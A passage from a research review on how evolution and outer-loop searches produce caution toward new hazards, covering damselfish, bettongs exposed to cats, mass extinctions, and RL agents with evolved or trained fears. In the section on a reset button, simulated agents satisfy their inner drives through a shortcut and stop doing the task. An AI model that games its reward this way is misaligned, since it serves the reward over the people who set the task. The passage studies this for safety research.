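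Ferrari, McCormick and colleagues (2015), in *Living in a risky world*, looked at whether this neophobia comes with better survival. They caught young damselfish on the Great Barrier Reef as the fish arrived from the open sea, when predators eat more than 60% of them within a day or two. For four days, half the fish received alarm chemicals in their tank three times a day at unpredictable times, and the other half received plain seawater. Each fish then went into a tank with food and a piece of coral to hide in, where the experimenters added the smell of an unfamiliar predatory fish. The fish from the risky tanks fed and swam much less. The fish from the calm tanks reacted to the smell no differently than to seawater.

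Other fish from the same treatments spent 22 hours in outdoor pools with a live predator, in groups of four. More of the high-risk fish survived, both with lizardfish, which ambush their prey, and with moonwrasse, which chase it. Fear of new smells may not be the only reason, because high-risk fish also started their escape about 60% faster when an object dropped into the water. The experiment could not separate the two effects.

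Lizardfish and moonwrasse hunt on the same reefs, so these predators were new to the individual fish but not to the species, and the survival results don't show protection against a novel hazard. A test with almond extract comes closer, because the extract was presumably absent from every reef where the fish's ancestors lived. Before any treatment, newly caught damselfish reacted about as strongly to it as to the smell of a predator. A new poison with an equally unfamiliar smell would probably have put them on guard too, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the claim that evolved danger priors cannot anticipate novel hazards.

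Fish that had spent ten days in a quiet laboratory no longer reacted to the almond extract or to the predator. Damselfish may therefore arrive at the reef wary of everything and relax if nothing bad happens. The experiment can't show that this initial wariness is inborn, because the fish had spent about three weeks at sea, where they could have met danger.

Their caution has several limits:

- **It reduces feeding.** A hiding fish is not eating. Ferrari and colleagues take the disappearance of neophobia in calm conditions as a sign that it costs more than it is worth there.
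- **It can fade.** In newly arrived fish the effect of the four risky days lasted at least two weeks. In fish that had first spent ten days in the laboratory, it was gone a week after the treatment ended.
- **Fish learn to ignore new smells that bring no harm.** This saves them a good deal of needless hiding, but they would presumably also learn to ignore a poison that takes weeks to act.
- **An old cue strengthens it.** A danger that killed fish without damaging their skin would not release the alarm chemicals that made the treated fish so wary.

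The pessimistic agents in the mathematical models distrust anything unprecedented, no matter how well things have gone so far. Damselfish distrust new things less consistently, and a long period without danger leaves them unprepared.

Similar effects occur in other species and at other ages. *Embryonic background risk promotes the survival of tadpoles facing surface predators* (2018) reports that tadpoles benefited from risk they experienced in the egg. Thapa, Salahinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish*, found that background risk made zebrafish neophobic and also made them behave more anxiously.

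### Defences that outlast a predator

A defence that no longer prevents any losses should gradually decay. In 2006 the behavioural ecologist Daniel Blumstein proposed the multipredator hypothesis to explain why some defences last anyway. Most prey have several predators, and the traits that protect against them may be inherited or used together. If one predator disappears while another remains, selection continues to maintain the whole set, including defences against the missing predator. Once all the predators are gone, the set should decay.

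The Greek lizards fit this hypothesis but don't test it well, because lizards with more predators have a direct reason to be warier, whether or not their defences come as a set. A better test would look at how prey respond to a predator they have lost while another is still present. Australia's fenced havens, which keep out cats and foxes, make such a test possible. As the hypothesis predicts, mammals bred in havens without predators lost traits they needed to detect and escape them, according to the Biodiversity Council. Researchers have therefore studied whether keeping a native predator, a small marsupial carnivore called the chuditch, inside the fence preserves those traits.

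Burrowing bettongs, small relatives of kangaroos, died out on the Australian mainland in the twentieth century. Today's animals descend from island populations that had lived without mammalian predators for about 7,000 years. Arid Recovery reports that bettongs with no experience of dogs or foxes responded better to a plastic model of a dog than to one of a fox. They did not react to the smell of Tasmanian devils, although their ancestors had lived with devils before the islands separated from the mainland. Bettongs may have kept an aversion to a predator's shape but lost an aversion to a predator's smell.

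Arid Recovery attributes the response to the dog model to a long history with dingoes and with thylacines, the extinct dog-like marsupials. But dingoes probably reached Australia after rising seas had cut off the islands. If so, these bettongs' ancestors never met a dingo, and the response is an old aversion to thylacines that extends to dogs because the two look alike, much as people's fear of vipers seems to extend to vipers from other continents. The fox model evidently didn't look enough like a thylacine.

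### Adding cats on purpose

If a species' caution depends on the predators it evolved with, adding a new predator to its environment should produce caution toward that predator. Moseby, Blumstein and Letnic (2015), in *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté*, proposed letting threatened species live with a controlled number of introduced predators, such as cats. Individuals could learn from their encounters, and the population could evolve as the predators killed the least wary animals.

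An earlier release at Arid Recovery had already shown how much the type of predator matters. In 2008 researchers moved 66 bettongs into a 26-square-kilometre paddock that contained at least one cat, and the population lasted more than three years. Then a single fox got in through a hole in the fence. Within about two months bettong tracks fell from 28.6 to 6.0 per kilometre, and about a year later the population was extinct. Living with cats had not prepared the bettongs for a fox, though possibly nothing would have.

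In 2014 researchers tried again with 353 bettongs and 47 bilbies, and added more cats some months later. Moseby, Letnic and colleagues (2019) report in *Understanding predator densities for successful co-existence of alien predators and threatened prey* that both species bred and increased while cat numbers were low. Researchers then released animals from both backgrounds together to test whether those that had lived with cats would do better than naive ones in a new place with cats.

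| Release | Period | Cat-exposed animals that survived | Naive animals that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilbies, 2017 | 40 days | 67% | 29% |
| Bettongs, 2017 (moderate cat density) | about 100 days | 3 of 19 | 1 of 20 |
| Bettongs, 2018 (low cat density) | about 250 days | 9 of 24 | 10 of 24 |

Ross, Letnic and colleagues (2019), in *Reversing the effects of evolutionary prey naiveté through controlled predator exposure*, fitted transmitters to 21 bilbies that had lived with cats for two years and 21 that had not. The result was encouraging, because the exposed bilbies survived better after release. In a small pen before the release, other bilbies from the exposed population had moved less and spent more time under cover than unexposed ones during the first five minutes, though the difference was gone after ten. The survival difference only just reached statistical significance, and the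 survival figures leave out 12 animals whose transmitters fell off. The animals also came from just two paddocks, so another difference between the paddocks might have contributed. Ross and colleagues could not tell whether the exposed bilbies had learned to be careful or whether cats had already eaten the careless ones.

Living with cats for three or more years made no measurable difference to bettongs' survival after release. *Individual traits influence survival of a reintroduced marsupial* (Bannister, Letnic and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the changes in these bettongs were still too small to matter, or that cats are too effective as predators for the changes to help. The study included so few animals that it could also have missed a modest benefit. Cat density affected survival much more than whether the bettongs had lived with cats before. The estimated chance of surviving 100 days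 was 10% in the first release and 96% in the second, after the researchers had removed most of the cats.

The exposed bettongs had nevertheless changed. Moseby, Van der Weyde and colleagues, in *Addressing prey naivety in native mammals by accelerating selection for antipredator traits*, followed them for five years. At the start, both populations let a person with a headlamp come equally close. After several years, the exposed bettongs fled from about twice as far away as the others. They also had longer hind feet, which may help them escape, and in the first years those with longer feet were more likely to survive among cats.

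To test whether the difference was inherited, the researchers moved mothers from both populations into one pen without cats and measured the young they raised there. The offspring of exposed mothers had feet about 2.6 millimetres longer. That points to inheritance, although there were only 21 offspring and mothers can affect their young in other ways. In a related experiment by Moseby (2024), some behavioural differences, including responses to cat scent and to a model cat, were still present up to seven months after the animals were separated from the cats, but others did not persist.

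Some of this caution may extend beyond cats. Arid Recovery reports that cat-exposed bettongs also approached the scent of Tasmanian devils slowly and carefully, whereas naive bettongs ignored it. Experience with a new predator may have made the exposed bettongs warier of predator smells in general or revived an old response to devils.

How heavily animals are exposed to a predator also matters. By late 2017 the cats in the paddock had bred to about two per square kilometre, and bettong numbers crashed. Moseby and colleagues detected no advantage for bettongs with longer feet during the crash, possibly because the cats were killing bettongs regardless of their traits.

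These trials support the idea that caution follows the selection environment, at least for behaviour. But people had to know about cats before they could add them, just as a designer must know about a hazard before adding it to an agent's training. Larger-scale work is under way in Sturt National Park in New South Wales, where UNSW (2025) reports the release of about 200 bilbies into a training zone beyond the fences. UNSW's *Back from the brink* describes a later release there that added burrowing bettongs, with the aim of preparing them for foxes as well as cats.

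### Surviving without recognising the danger

The burrowing bettong survived the arrival of cats and foxes, though it was unprepared for them, because some of its populations lived on islands the predators never reached. The desert bettong also disappeared from the whole mainland, but it had no island populations and is now extinct. *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* (2026) uses such pairs in a dispute over whether introduced predators caused Australia's extinctions. The pairs also illustrate how living out of a predator's reach can protect a species whether or not it fears that predator.

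The fossil record allows a test of this kind of protection on a much larger scale. About 66 million years ago, at the end of the Cretaceous, an asteroid struck Earth and most species died out. For the species alive at the time, the impact was about as novel as a natural catastrophe can be. Earlier impacts had happened, but much too long before for selection to have maintained a defence against them, because a trait that otherwise lowers fitness is soon lost when the disaster it protects against is rare.

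In 1986 the palaeontologist David Jablonski compared the marine molluscs that survived in ordinary times with those that survived the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous. In ordinary times, groups did better if they contained many species, if each species was widespread, or if their larvae fed while drifting in the plankton. None of these traits made a detectable difference in the mass extinction. Instead, a genus (a group of closely related species) did better if it was widespread as a whole. A genus could be widespread even if each of its species lived in only one region.

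A simple calculation shows why spread should help. Suppose a disaster wipes out a genus in any given region with probability 0.9. A genus that lives in one region has a 10% chance of surviving. If it lives in ten regions whose fates are independent, its chance of surviving somewhere is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

Being widespread should protect a lineage less as a disaster becomes more global, because the same darkness and cold could kill it in every region at once.

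Later research broadly supports Jablonski's contrast, though a wide range now looks like a weakened advantage in mass extinctions and not a special protection against them. *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions* (2023) found that mollusc genera with narrow ranges were still more likely to die out in mass extinctions, but by a smaller margin than in ordinary times. The end-Cretaceous extinction has the best fossil coverage of the five major ones, so it may account for much of that result. *Selectivity of mass extinctions*, a review from the same year, also describes the benefit of a wide range as greatly reduced. *How predictable are mass extinction events?* (2023) found that range and the number of species in a genus were the main predictors of survival through most of geological history, except during mass extinctions.

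Fossils show which groups lasted and what they had in common, but not whether any mollusc behaved cautiously. A widespread genus may have had other advantages, such as tolerance of many climates. Sampling is also a concern, because widespread animals leave fossils in more places, but *How predictable are mass extinction events?* cites a simulation suggesting that palaeontologists can still reconstruct ancient ranges reliably.

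Mass extinctions were not simply random, but a trait that has predicted survival for millions of years can stop predicting it. *Identifying the most surprising victims of mass extinction events* proposes fitting a model to extinctions in ordinary times, then looking for groups that died out in a mass extinction even though the model predicted they would survive. This is much like testing an artificial agent outside its training conditions.

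Dormancy is another possible protection. Diatoms are single-celled algae that need light, and some form tough resting stages when light or nutrients run short. Also in 1986, Kitchell, Clark and Gombos argued that this ability helped diatoms survive the end of the Cretaceous, when dust and soot probably blocked the sun. The resting stages had evolved for ordinary bad seasons. This evidence is more tentative than the evidence on molluscs because it concerns one group of algae, and diatoms that form resting stages may also differ from other diatoms in where they live.

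If the argument is right, the diatoms responded to a lack of light or nutrients and didn't need to detect an asteroid. The same response would work whether the shortage came from a polar winter, a volcano or an impact. Dormancy still depends on an old cue, but that cue is the shortage itself rather than its cause. Dormancy therefore protects against many unfamiliar causes, if they produce a familiar kind of shortage and conditions improve before the resting stages die.

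A wide geographic range can protect a lineage even when its members have no cue that a danger is present. This protection fails when the danger can reach every refuge, as cats would if someone took them to the bettongs' last islands. It also doesn't protect individuals, since a genus that survived in only one of ten regions still lost every member in the other nine.

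## Simulations that evolve rewards and fears

Nobody watched bettongs or molluscs evolve their traits, so biologists have to reconstruct the selection environment from islands, fossils and living relatives. In a simulation, researchers choose the selection environment and can record every candidate the outer loop tries. They can then add a hazard they know was absent during selection and see how agents with the winning candidate cope.

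### A reward that carried over to a new task

Metoyer searched for inborn drives that would help agents learn in small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. Each agent has four needs. Seeing a new view relieves one of them, and picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box relieve the others. Every need starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three numbers describe each need: its weight, how much relief its event brings, and how fast it grows back. A candidate reward is therefore a list of twelve numbers. If $h_k$ is the level of need $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight, the total drive is $V$, and the agent's inner reward at each step is the fall in $V$:

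$$V(h) = \sum_k w_k h_k^2, \qquad r_t = V(h_t) - V(h_{t+1})$$

The agent receives this in addition to a task reward, which it gets only when it completes the task.

The search covered 240 candidates. Half came from CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that concentrates its search near earlier successes, and half were random draws. Metoyer used each candidate to train six agents, three on a task that requires unlocking a door and reaching a goal, and three on a task that requires unlocking a door and picking up an object. The three best candidates from each method then went through 120 more runs with fresh random seeds, for a total of 1,560 runs. The score is the average success rate over all of training, so it depends on how early an agent learns as well as how well it performs by the end.

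Metoyer then trained new agents on the two familiar tasks and on a third task the search had never used, where several closed doors separate the agent from the key and the target.

| Inner reward | New task | Door and goal (used in search) | Door and object (used in search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best from CMA-ES | 0.457 | 0.837 | 0.349 |
| Best from random search | 0.298 | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| Bonus for new views | 0.064 | 0.603 | 0.006 |
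| None (task reward only) | 0.004 | 0.286 | 0.003 |
| Hand-designed drives | 0.768 | 0.903 | 0.073 |

The CMA-ES reward clearly helped on the new task, where agents with only the task reward learned almost nothing. But only 4 of the 20 agents with the CMA-ES reward had mastered the task by the end, compared with all 20 agents with the hand-designed drives. Those drives also respond to new views, but the only other events that relieve them on the new task are picking up the key and opening the locked door, so the designer had already built in which events mattered. The CMA-ES reward gives credit for the first door an agent opens or closes, but not for later doors. Metoyer suspects that agents use up this credit on an unimportant door before they reach the locked one, but has not tested the idea.

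This is only one new task, and like the old ones it requires a key and a door, but other work supports the same conclusion. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) found in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* that learned rewards still helped when the type of agent or the effects of its actions changed. Behaviour copied directly from earlier agents carried over less well. Zheng and colleagues explain that a reward captures what to aim for, while each agent learns for itself how to get it. This makes a reward adaptable, but it changes behaviour only through learning, and that slowness is a drawback when the first mistake is fatal.

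### A reset button that the search never included

One of the agents' seven actions normally does nothing in these tasks. Metoyer changed it to set all four needs to zero without penalty, and kept the rooms, keys and goals the same. On the familiar door-and-goal task, the average score of newly trained agents fell from 0.829 without the reset to 0.136 with it, and the number that mastered the task fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20.

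The reset is an unusual hazard because pressing the button does no damage in itself. It most resembles the evolutionary trap that catches mayflies on asphalt, where a signal that used to lead to something useful no longer does. The harm is also recoverable, since an engineer can remove the button and retrain the agent.

The winning reward's numbers show how the drives lost their value. Its total drive is about 0.64 at the start of an episode. An agent receives about 0.14 of this for the first new view, 0.16 for the first pickup, 0.24 for the first drop and 0.10 for the first change to a door. Without the reset, the agent has to handle keys and doors to collect most of the total, and it is more likely to find the goal by chance while doing so.

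With the reset, a single press at the start gives the whole 0.64. The needs for pickups, drops and doors never grow back in this reward, so those events then add nothing for the rest of the episode. A beginner acting at random presses the button about once every seven steps. Its chance of going 20 steps without a press is $(6/7)^{20}$, or about 5%, so if it takes more than 20 steps to find the key, picking it up will almost never add anything.

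Agents could still collect more reward by solving the task than by giving up on it. Metoyer (2026) checked this in *Satisfied, Not Solving* for an earlier hand-designed reward, using 200 room layouts. An agent that never reached the goal could collect at most 0.75 per episode, whereas one that pressed the button once or twice and then went to the goal could collect at least 1.46 in every layout. Trained agents with the button typically collected about 0.7, and only 2 of 80 learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without the button.

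Losing the guidance of the drives can't be the whole explanation, because agents with no drives did better. In the earlier experiments, 11 of 20 agents learned the task from the task reward alone, compared with 1 of 20 that had both drives and a reset. Metoyer suggests that the learning algorithm is partly responsible. It rescales each batch of experience, so frequent rewards for pressing may obscure the rare occasions when an agent reaches the goal. It's unclear whether this is right, because with rescaling turned off, even agents without drives never learned the task.

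The agents did not become addicted to the button, at least in the later study. Late in training they pressed it on 7.9% of steps, less often than the 14.3% expected from random choice. Their behaviour stayed close to random, while agents without the reset settled on a definite way of doing the task.

A small penalty for pressing the button solved the problem in the earlier experiments. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 agents learned the task, and with 0.1 all 20 did. Metoyer had predicted only 3 successes at the higher penalty. The penalty works like a handwritten danger prior, and an engineer can write it only if they know that the button exists.

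### Why the search could not prefer a safer reward

Some rewards in the search space would not have paid for a reset. Suppose pickups and doors have a weight of 0.5 each, their first events remove the whole need, and new views have a weight of zero. Drops have a weight of −1, but dropping something brings no relief, and none of the needs grows back. The need to drop things then stays at 0.5 whatever the agent does, so without a reset button it never affects the reward. At the start of an episode the total drive is

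$$0.25 \times (0.5 + 0.5 - 1) = 0$$

Pressing the button at that point gives the agent a reward of 0, and pressing it after a pickup gives −0.125. If the weight on drops were zero, the first press would give 0.25. Without the button, the two reward functions produce identical behaviour and scores. This is the tie from the selection argument, and both candidates lie within the space that Metoyer searched. The safer one might still have failed, because a press would also cancel later rewards for pickups and doors.

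Selection may even have favoured the vulnerable candidates, those whose positive weights make the reset rewarding. Across the 240 candidates, positive weights on pickups and doors went with higher scores, presumably because they reward agents for useful steps.

A search can also discard information that would help with a new hazard. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, evolved reward programs for the world of food and water and added up to four inputs that were random numbers. Progress slowed only a little, which suggests that the evolved programs soon ignored the extra inputs. Ignoring irrelevant inputs is sensible, but a sensor that matters only near a hazard absent from the search looks just as irrelevant while the search runs.

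### Fear of predators and attraction to pits

A hazard can also be present throughout evolution without producing an aversion. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, simulated up to 450 prey and 50 predators moving around a walled square. Animals reproduced when they had plenty of energy and died when they ran out of it, grew old or were eaten, rather than being selected by a fitness score.

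Each animal inherits four reward weights from its single parent, with random changes. The weights apply to eating, moving, seeing prey nearby and seeing predators nearby. In prey, a negative weight on seeing predators is a simple form of fear, because the penalty grows as the predator gets closer. The penalty applies while the predator is at a distance, so a young animal can learn from it without being caught. Newborns inherit no behaviour and have to learn it all.

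All the weights started near zero. After 10.24 million steps, or nearly 500 generations of prey, fear of predators was the dominant trait in three of the five runs under default conditions. In the other two, most prey were attracted to predators. Prey in those runs were also strongly attracted to each other, so Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups had replaced individual escape. In one of the runs where fear became dominant, a sociable lineage and a fearful one coexisted for millions of steps before the fearful one became more numerous.

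The same hazard in the same selection environment therefore produced opposite danger priors. Prey also evolved stronger fear when predators had wider mouths and could catch them more easily. When food was plentiful, most prey were attracted to predators, even though there were more predators than in the other food conditions. This last result may not be typical, because extinctions ruled out all but 5 of the 13 runs.

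Kanagawa and Doya also replaced the predators with stationary pits. Hitting a pit took away 10 units of energy, as much as ten pieces of food provided. Yet in all five runs they reported, the animals evolved an attraction to pits. They left out two other runs in which the population died out, so nobody can tell from the results whether attraction to pits contributed to those extinctions.

Food probably explains the attraction. It appeared at random places but collected around the pits, presumably because animals ate less of it there. Well-fed animals could survive three or four collisions, so the extra food could be worth the risk, although many animals in one run died close to pits. In terms of the rule $pL > c$, the hazard was common and the loss considerable, but avoiding pits meant giving up too much food.

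The form of the reward made caution harder to evolve. A sensible animal would approach a pit for the food and stop just short of the edge. But the inherited weight applies to closeness to the nearest pit, so a positive weight gives the largest reward on contact. The reward also has no term for pain or lost energy. If collisions had carried a penalty, the animals might have learned to take the food and avoid the edge.

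Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunting was probably important for the evolution of fear. Their comparison of predators with pits can't isolate the effect of hunting, because the pits were also less deadly, constant in number and surrounded by food. A moving hazard no deadlier than a pit would be a better test.

The simulation also does not show whether fear of predators would carry over to a new danger, because the animals' sensors identify each kind of object perfectly and each kind has its own weight. A deer mouse can respond to an artificial shadow because it looks like a hawk, but the simulated animals cannot mistake a new object for a familiar one.

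### Damage sensors in a simulated knee

An outer loop can also evolve what an agent can sense. *Evolving Afferent Architectures* (Maass, Janzen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bricklayer's knee over several decades of work. An agent decides how hard the bricklayer works, and the work gradually damages the knee. The agent can't observe the accumulated damage directly, so it depends on 64 evolved sensors.

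Each sensor combines signals such as stress, strain and shear (a sideways force on the tissue) and responds when the result passes a threshold. The response builds up under lasting strain and fades afterwards. A weighted average of all the responses gives a risk signal between 0 and 1, which the agent can observe and which reduces its reward. The outer loop uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm, to choose the sensors' settings and scores them by how much work the trained agents do and how much damage results.

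These signals are more general than the sight of a predator. Stress and strain can come from bricks, a fall or an unfamiliar machine, so a sensor for them could respond to a new cause of injury. Diatoms have a similar advantage if they respond to a shortage of light no matter what blocks the sun.

Another component compares the knee's next state with what a model of a healthy knee would predict, and its warning grows with the difference. This is a fairly broad danger prior, because the agent doesn't need to know what went wrong. When Maass and colleagues removed this component, the measured damage rose from −0.045 to 4.01. The negative value is odd, because they define damage as never falling below zero. Replacing the evolved sensors with hand-designed ones lowered average task performance from 0.166 to 0.012.

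The prediction-error signal requires someone to supply the model of a healthy knee and choose which features to compare. An injury that doesn't alter those features would produce no warning, and a harmless but unusual movement might trigger one.

Maass and colleagues tested the sensors on a normal knee, one with a torn ligament and one with an overloaded meniscus, the cartilage that cushions the joint. The risk signal was about equally stable with age in all three. But the sensors had evolved on a mix that included all three conditions, so the result doesn't show that they protect against an unseen injury. Evolving the sensors without the torn ligament and then trying them on it would be a better test.

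Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. In the main experiments, the risk signal hardly changed between the ages of 20 and 80, and older agents chose lighter work. In a longer training run described in an appendix, the signal rose from 0.13 to 0.95, and agents of every age settled on actions close to the maximum. Until someone explains the difference, the evidence that these sensors produce sensible caution is weak.

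### Learning rules from many games

Metoyer's search used two similar tasks, and a broader selection environment might produce something more general. The best evidence for this comes from outer loops that search for a learning rule, which determines how an agent changes its behaviour after experience. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) reports that a rule discovered entirely in toy worlds also worked on Atari video games.

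*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) did this on a much larger scale. Its learning rule was a neural network that started out random. Many agents used the same rule, each in its own environment, and the outer loop repeatedly adjusted the rule to improve their performance. One version, developed on 57 Atari games, successfully trained agents on two other collections of games without further adjustment, even though what the agents could see and do there was very different.

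The researchers then added those two collections to the selection environment, bringing the total to 103, and discovered a second rule. They tested both rules on three more games that they had not used to discover either one. Across the benchmarks, the discovered rules matched or beat the best existing ones, and the discovered rules improved as the number, variety and difficulty of the environments increased.

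This is good evidence that an outer loop can prepare agents for situations it doesn't contain. But the ability that carried over was learning from reward, and in a video game an agent can lose, start again and learn from the loss. A learning rule that needs a hundred deaths to master a game counts as excellent if other rules need a thousand, but it would be useless against a danger that allows no second attempt.

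Faster learning could still provide some protection. If a new hazard causes small injuries before it kills, an agent that learns from a few of them will survive more often than one that needs many. The benefit disappears when there is no survivable warning, as in the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

### Testing for protection from new hazards

A reward that helps an agent with new tasks may not protect it from new hazards. New tasks are easier when old cues keep their meaning. Metoyer's reward helped in unfamiliar rooms because picking up keys and opening doors was still useful there, but it failed in a familiar room when the agent could relieve a need without doing anything useful. A single example can't show how often rewards that transfer to new tasks fail to protect against new hazards.

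None of these studies directly measures protection from an unseen, irreversible hazard. An experiment could do so with a dozen families of hazards that cause harm in different ways, such as pits, predators, slow poisons and doors that lock permanently. Researchers would exclude four families from every search, then run separate searches with zero, two, four or eight of the others in the selection environment. Each search would use the same total amount of training, so that only the variety of hazards differed.

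Agents with the winning rewards would practise in safe rooms and then meet a hazard from one of the excluded families. Contact would kill the agent, so the test would count how many survive the first encounter. Each excluded hazard would come in three versions, with a cue that had accompanied danger during the search, a cue that had accompanied food, or an entirely new cue. Some rooms would contain new but harmless objects, because otherwise an agent that hides from everything would get a perfect score. Separate new tasks without hazards would measure ordinary transfer.

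The strong form of the claim predicts that a more varied search won't improve survival with any version of the excluded hazards. The weak form allows improvement where the cue is an old sign of danger, and suggests that results will be worst where the cue used to mean food. If survival also rose with entirely new cues, and the agents still explored the harmless objects, the search would have produced a useful broad danger prior. Adding a prediction-error signal like the one in the knee simulation to half of the searches would show whether the signal makes such a prior more likely.

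If half of the unprepared agents died at the first encounter, researchers would need about 90 agents per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%. They would also need to repeat each search several times, since one search produces only one winning reward. In Metoyer's study, all three finalists from CMA-ES scored lower when retested and all three from random search scored higher, which reversed their order. The computing is affordable at this scale, as Metoyer's whole project cost about $29 in rented processor time.

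An easier first step would be to repeat Metoyer's search with the reset button included. If the new winner resisted the button, researchers could test it on a different shortcut, such as a screen that shows endless new pictures at the press of a key. Resistance to the button alone would show only that the search can handle a problem its designer already knows about.

Researchers would have invented even the excluded hazards, so these might all share features that a real surprise would lack. Randomly generated worlds could reduce this problem. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) replaced human-designed games with sixteen environments made from random neural networks and used them to discover a learning rule. It is still unclear whether longer training on such worlds can produce a rule that performs comparably to those discovered on ordinary games.

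## Experiments with caution designed or trained into artificial agents

Metoyer's penalty on the reset button worked because someone already knew about the button. Engineers who want a cautious agent usually know less about the dangers it will face, but they still have to decide what should trigger its caution. They have tried triggers ranging from narrow ones, such as the last few moments before a recorded accident, to broad ones, such as any loss of future options.

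### Fear learned from accidents

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) addresses a problem with deep Q-networks (DQNs), which are neural networks that estimate how much reward will follow from each action and keep adjusting to recent experience. Once a DQN has learned to avoid a disaster, its recent experience no longer includes that disaster. The network gradually forgets the danger, and its behaviour can drift back towards it. A large penalty for the disaster doesn't help, because the network forgets the penalty too.

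The toy problem Adventure Seeker shows how an agent can learn to avoid a danger and then lose that caution with further training. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 left or right each turn, plus some noise. The reward each turn equals the player's position, so it increases uphill to the right, but going past either end means falling off and ending the episode. A deep Q-network (DQN) quickly learns to turn back before the edge. With further training, it ends up always moving right, which from the middle of the hill means falling off after about 50 moves.

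Intrinsic fear adds a second network, the fear model $F$. Whenever the agent has an accident, the program files the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier states of that episode as safe. It keeps the dangerous states for good and trains the fear model on equal numbers of each kind, so old accidents don't fade. For any state, $F$ estimates the probability that a catastrophe will follow within those few steps. The DQN then learns towards this target:

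$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s')$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, the middle term is the best future reward the network predicts from the next state $s'$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear. In Adventure Seeker $\lambda$ was 40, so a fear reading of 90% subtracts 36 points, while a turn on the hill gives a reward of at most 1. All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling off within 14 runs.

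The length of the dangerous period mattered in Cart-Pole, where an agent keeps a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. With a short period, some agents kept having many accidents. Their fear model reacted only in the last five steps, too late to save the pole, so Lipton and colleagues extended the period to 20 steps. They also tried three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the fearful agents scored more and died less often. In Seaquest, they scored more but died about as often, perhaps because they had found a way to trade lives for points.

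Fear need not ruin an agent's performance. Lipton and colleagues prove that an agent trained with fear loses at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ of average reward if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy spends at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its time in dangerous states. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss is at most 0.005. Raising $\lambda$ to 40 raises this limit to 0.4, which is a weak guarantee when the maximum reward is 1.

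All of these methods require accidents, and before the first one the fear model has no examples to learn from. Cart-Pole has four kinds of failure, since the pole can fall either way and the cart can run off either side of the screen. If an agent's recorded accidents all involved the pole, its fear model would predict danger at the screen's edge only by chance. Lipton and colleagues say that their method needs only the ability to recognise a catastrophe after the fact. That is easy to meet in a video game, where a lost life does no lasting harm. A manufacturer could collect accidents from simulators or other robots, so that one machine learns from another's crash, but the accident still has to happen somewhere and someone has to survive to record it.

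### Fear learned from a demonstration

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, wanted an agent to learn fear without having the accident, much as a child learns from a parent's warning. In their simulated street scene, the agent has to reach a goal along a pavement. Stepping into the street ends the episode without any penalty, so an agent that learns only from reward gets no information about what killed it.

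The researchers recorded 38 short sequences in which an agent headed for the fatal spot within three actions, and 38 in which it took three actions in other directions. They trained a network with a memory to tell the two sets apart. While a new agent explores, this network compares the agent's last few views with the stored sequences and produces a score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives a negative reward. With a threshold of 0.25, the agent is penalized for anything that vaguely resembles walking into the street, and with 0.95 only for close copies of the recordings.

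| Source of fear | Average episode length (maximum 150 steps) | Average fear penalty per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115.1 | 0 |
| Single images | 60.8 | −29.6 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | −6.2 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | −3.6 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | −9.5 |

An older version of the idea, in which agents feared single images, made them die sooner. The fear penalized the agent constantly, by about 0.49 points per step on average. At that rate, an agent that survived for 150 steps would lose about 73 points, while one that died after 61 steps lost only 30. Walking into the street was the quickest way for the agent to end the penalty.

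Agents with a fear of sequences lasted 14 to 20 steps longer than agents without fear at the two lower thresholds, but slightly fewer steps at the highest. Sanchez and colleagues say in one place that episodes were longest at the low threshold, but their averages are highest at the middle one. With only five runs per setting, the difference between the two is too small to distinguish from chance.

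None of these agents learned the task. Their average task reward was at most 0.001, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that starts from a policy already known to work. It's hard to tell how much of the longer survival reflects skill at avoiding the street, because an agent that lingers far from both the street and the goal also survives a long time.

The person recording the demonstrations has to know what is fatal. Like the warning call in Lind and colleagues' simulation, a demonstration can protect an agent from a danger that is new to it only if someone else already knows about that danger.

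### Penalties for losing options

Irreversibility is a much broader danger cue than appearance, because it covers harms that look nothing alike, such as a death on a street and a broken vase. Lipton and colleagues mention a 2012 definition by Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel, which counts a state as a fatality if the agent cannot get from it back to its starting state. This definition needs no list of accidents, but it is too strict for most tasks because it would count cooking an egg. Later designs measured how much an agent's actions had reduced its later options.

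Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed one such measure, relative reachability, in 2018. It compares the current state $s$ with a baseline state $s'$, for example the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The measure is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach every other state $x$:

$$d(s, s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

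The set $S$ contains all the states. $R(s; x)$ is 0 if the agent can never get from $s$ to $x$, and otherwise is higher the sooner the agent can get there, up to a maximum of 1. The agent's reward is reduced by $\beta d$, where $\beta$ is a weight that the designer chooses.

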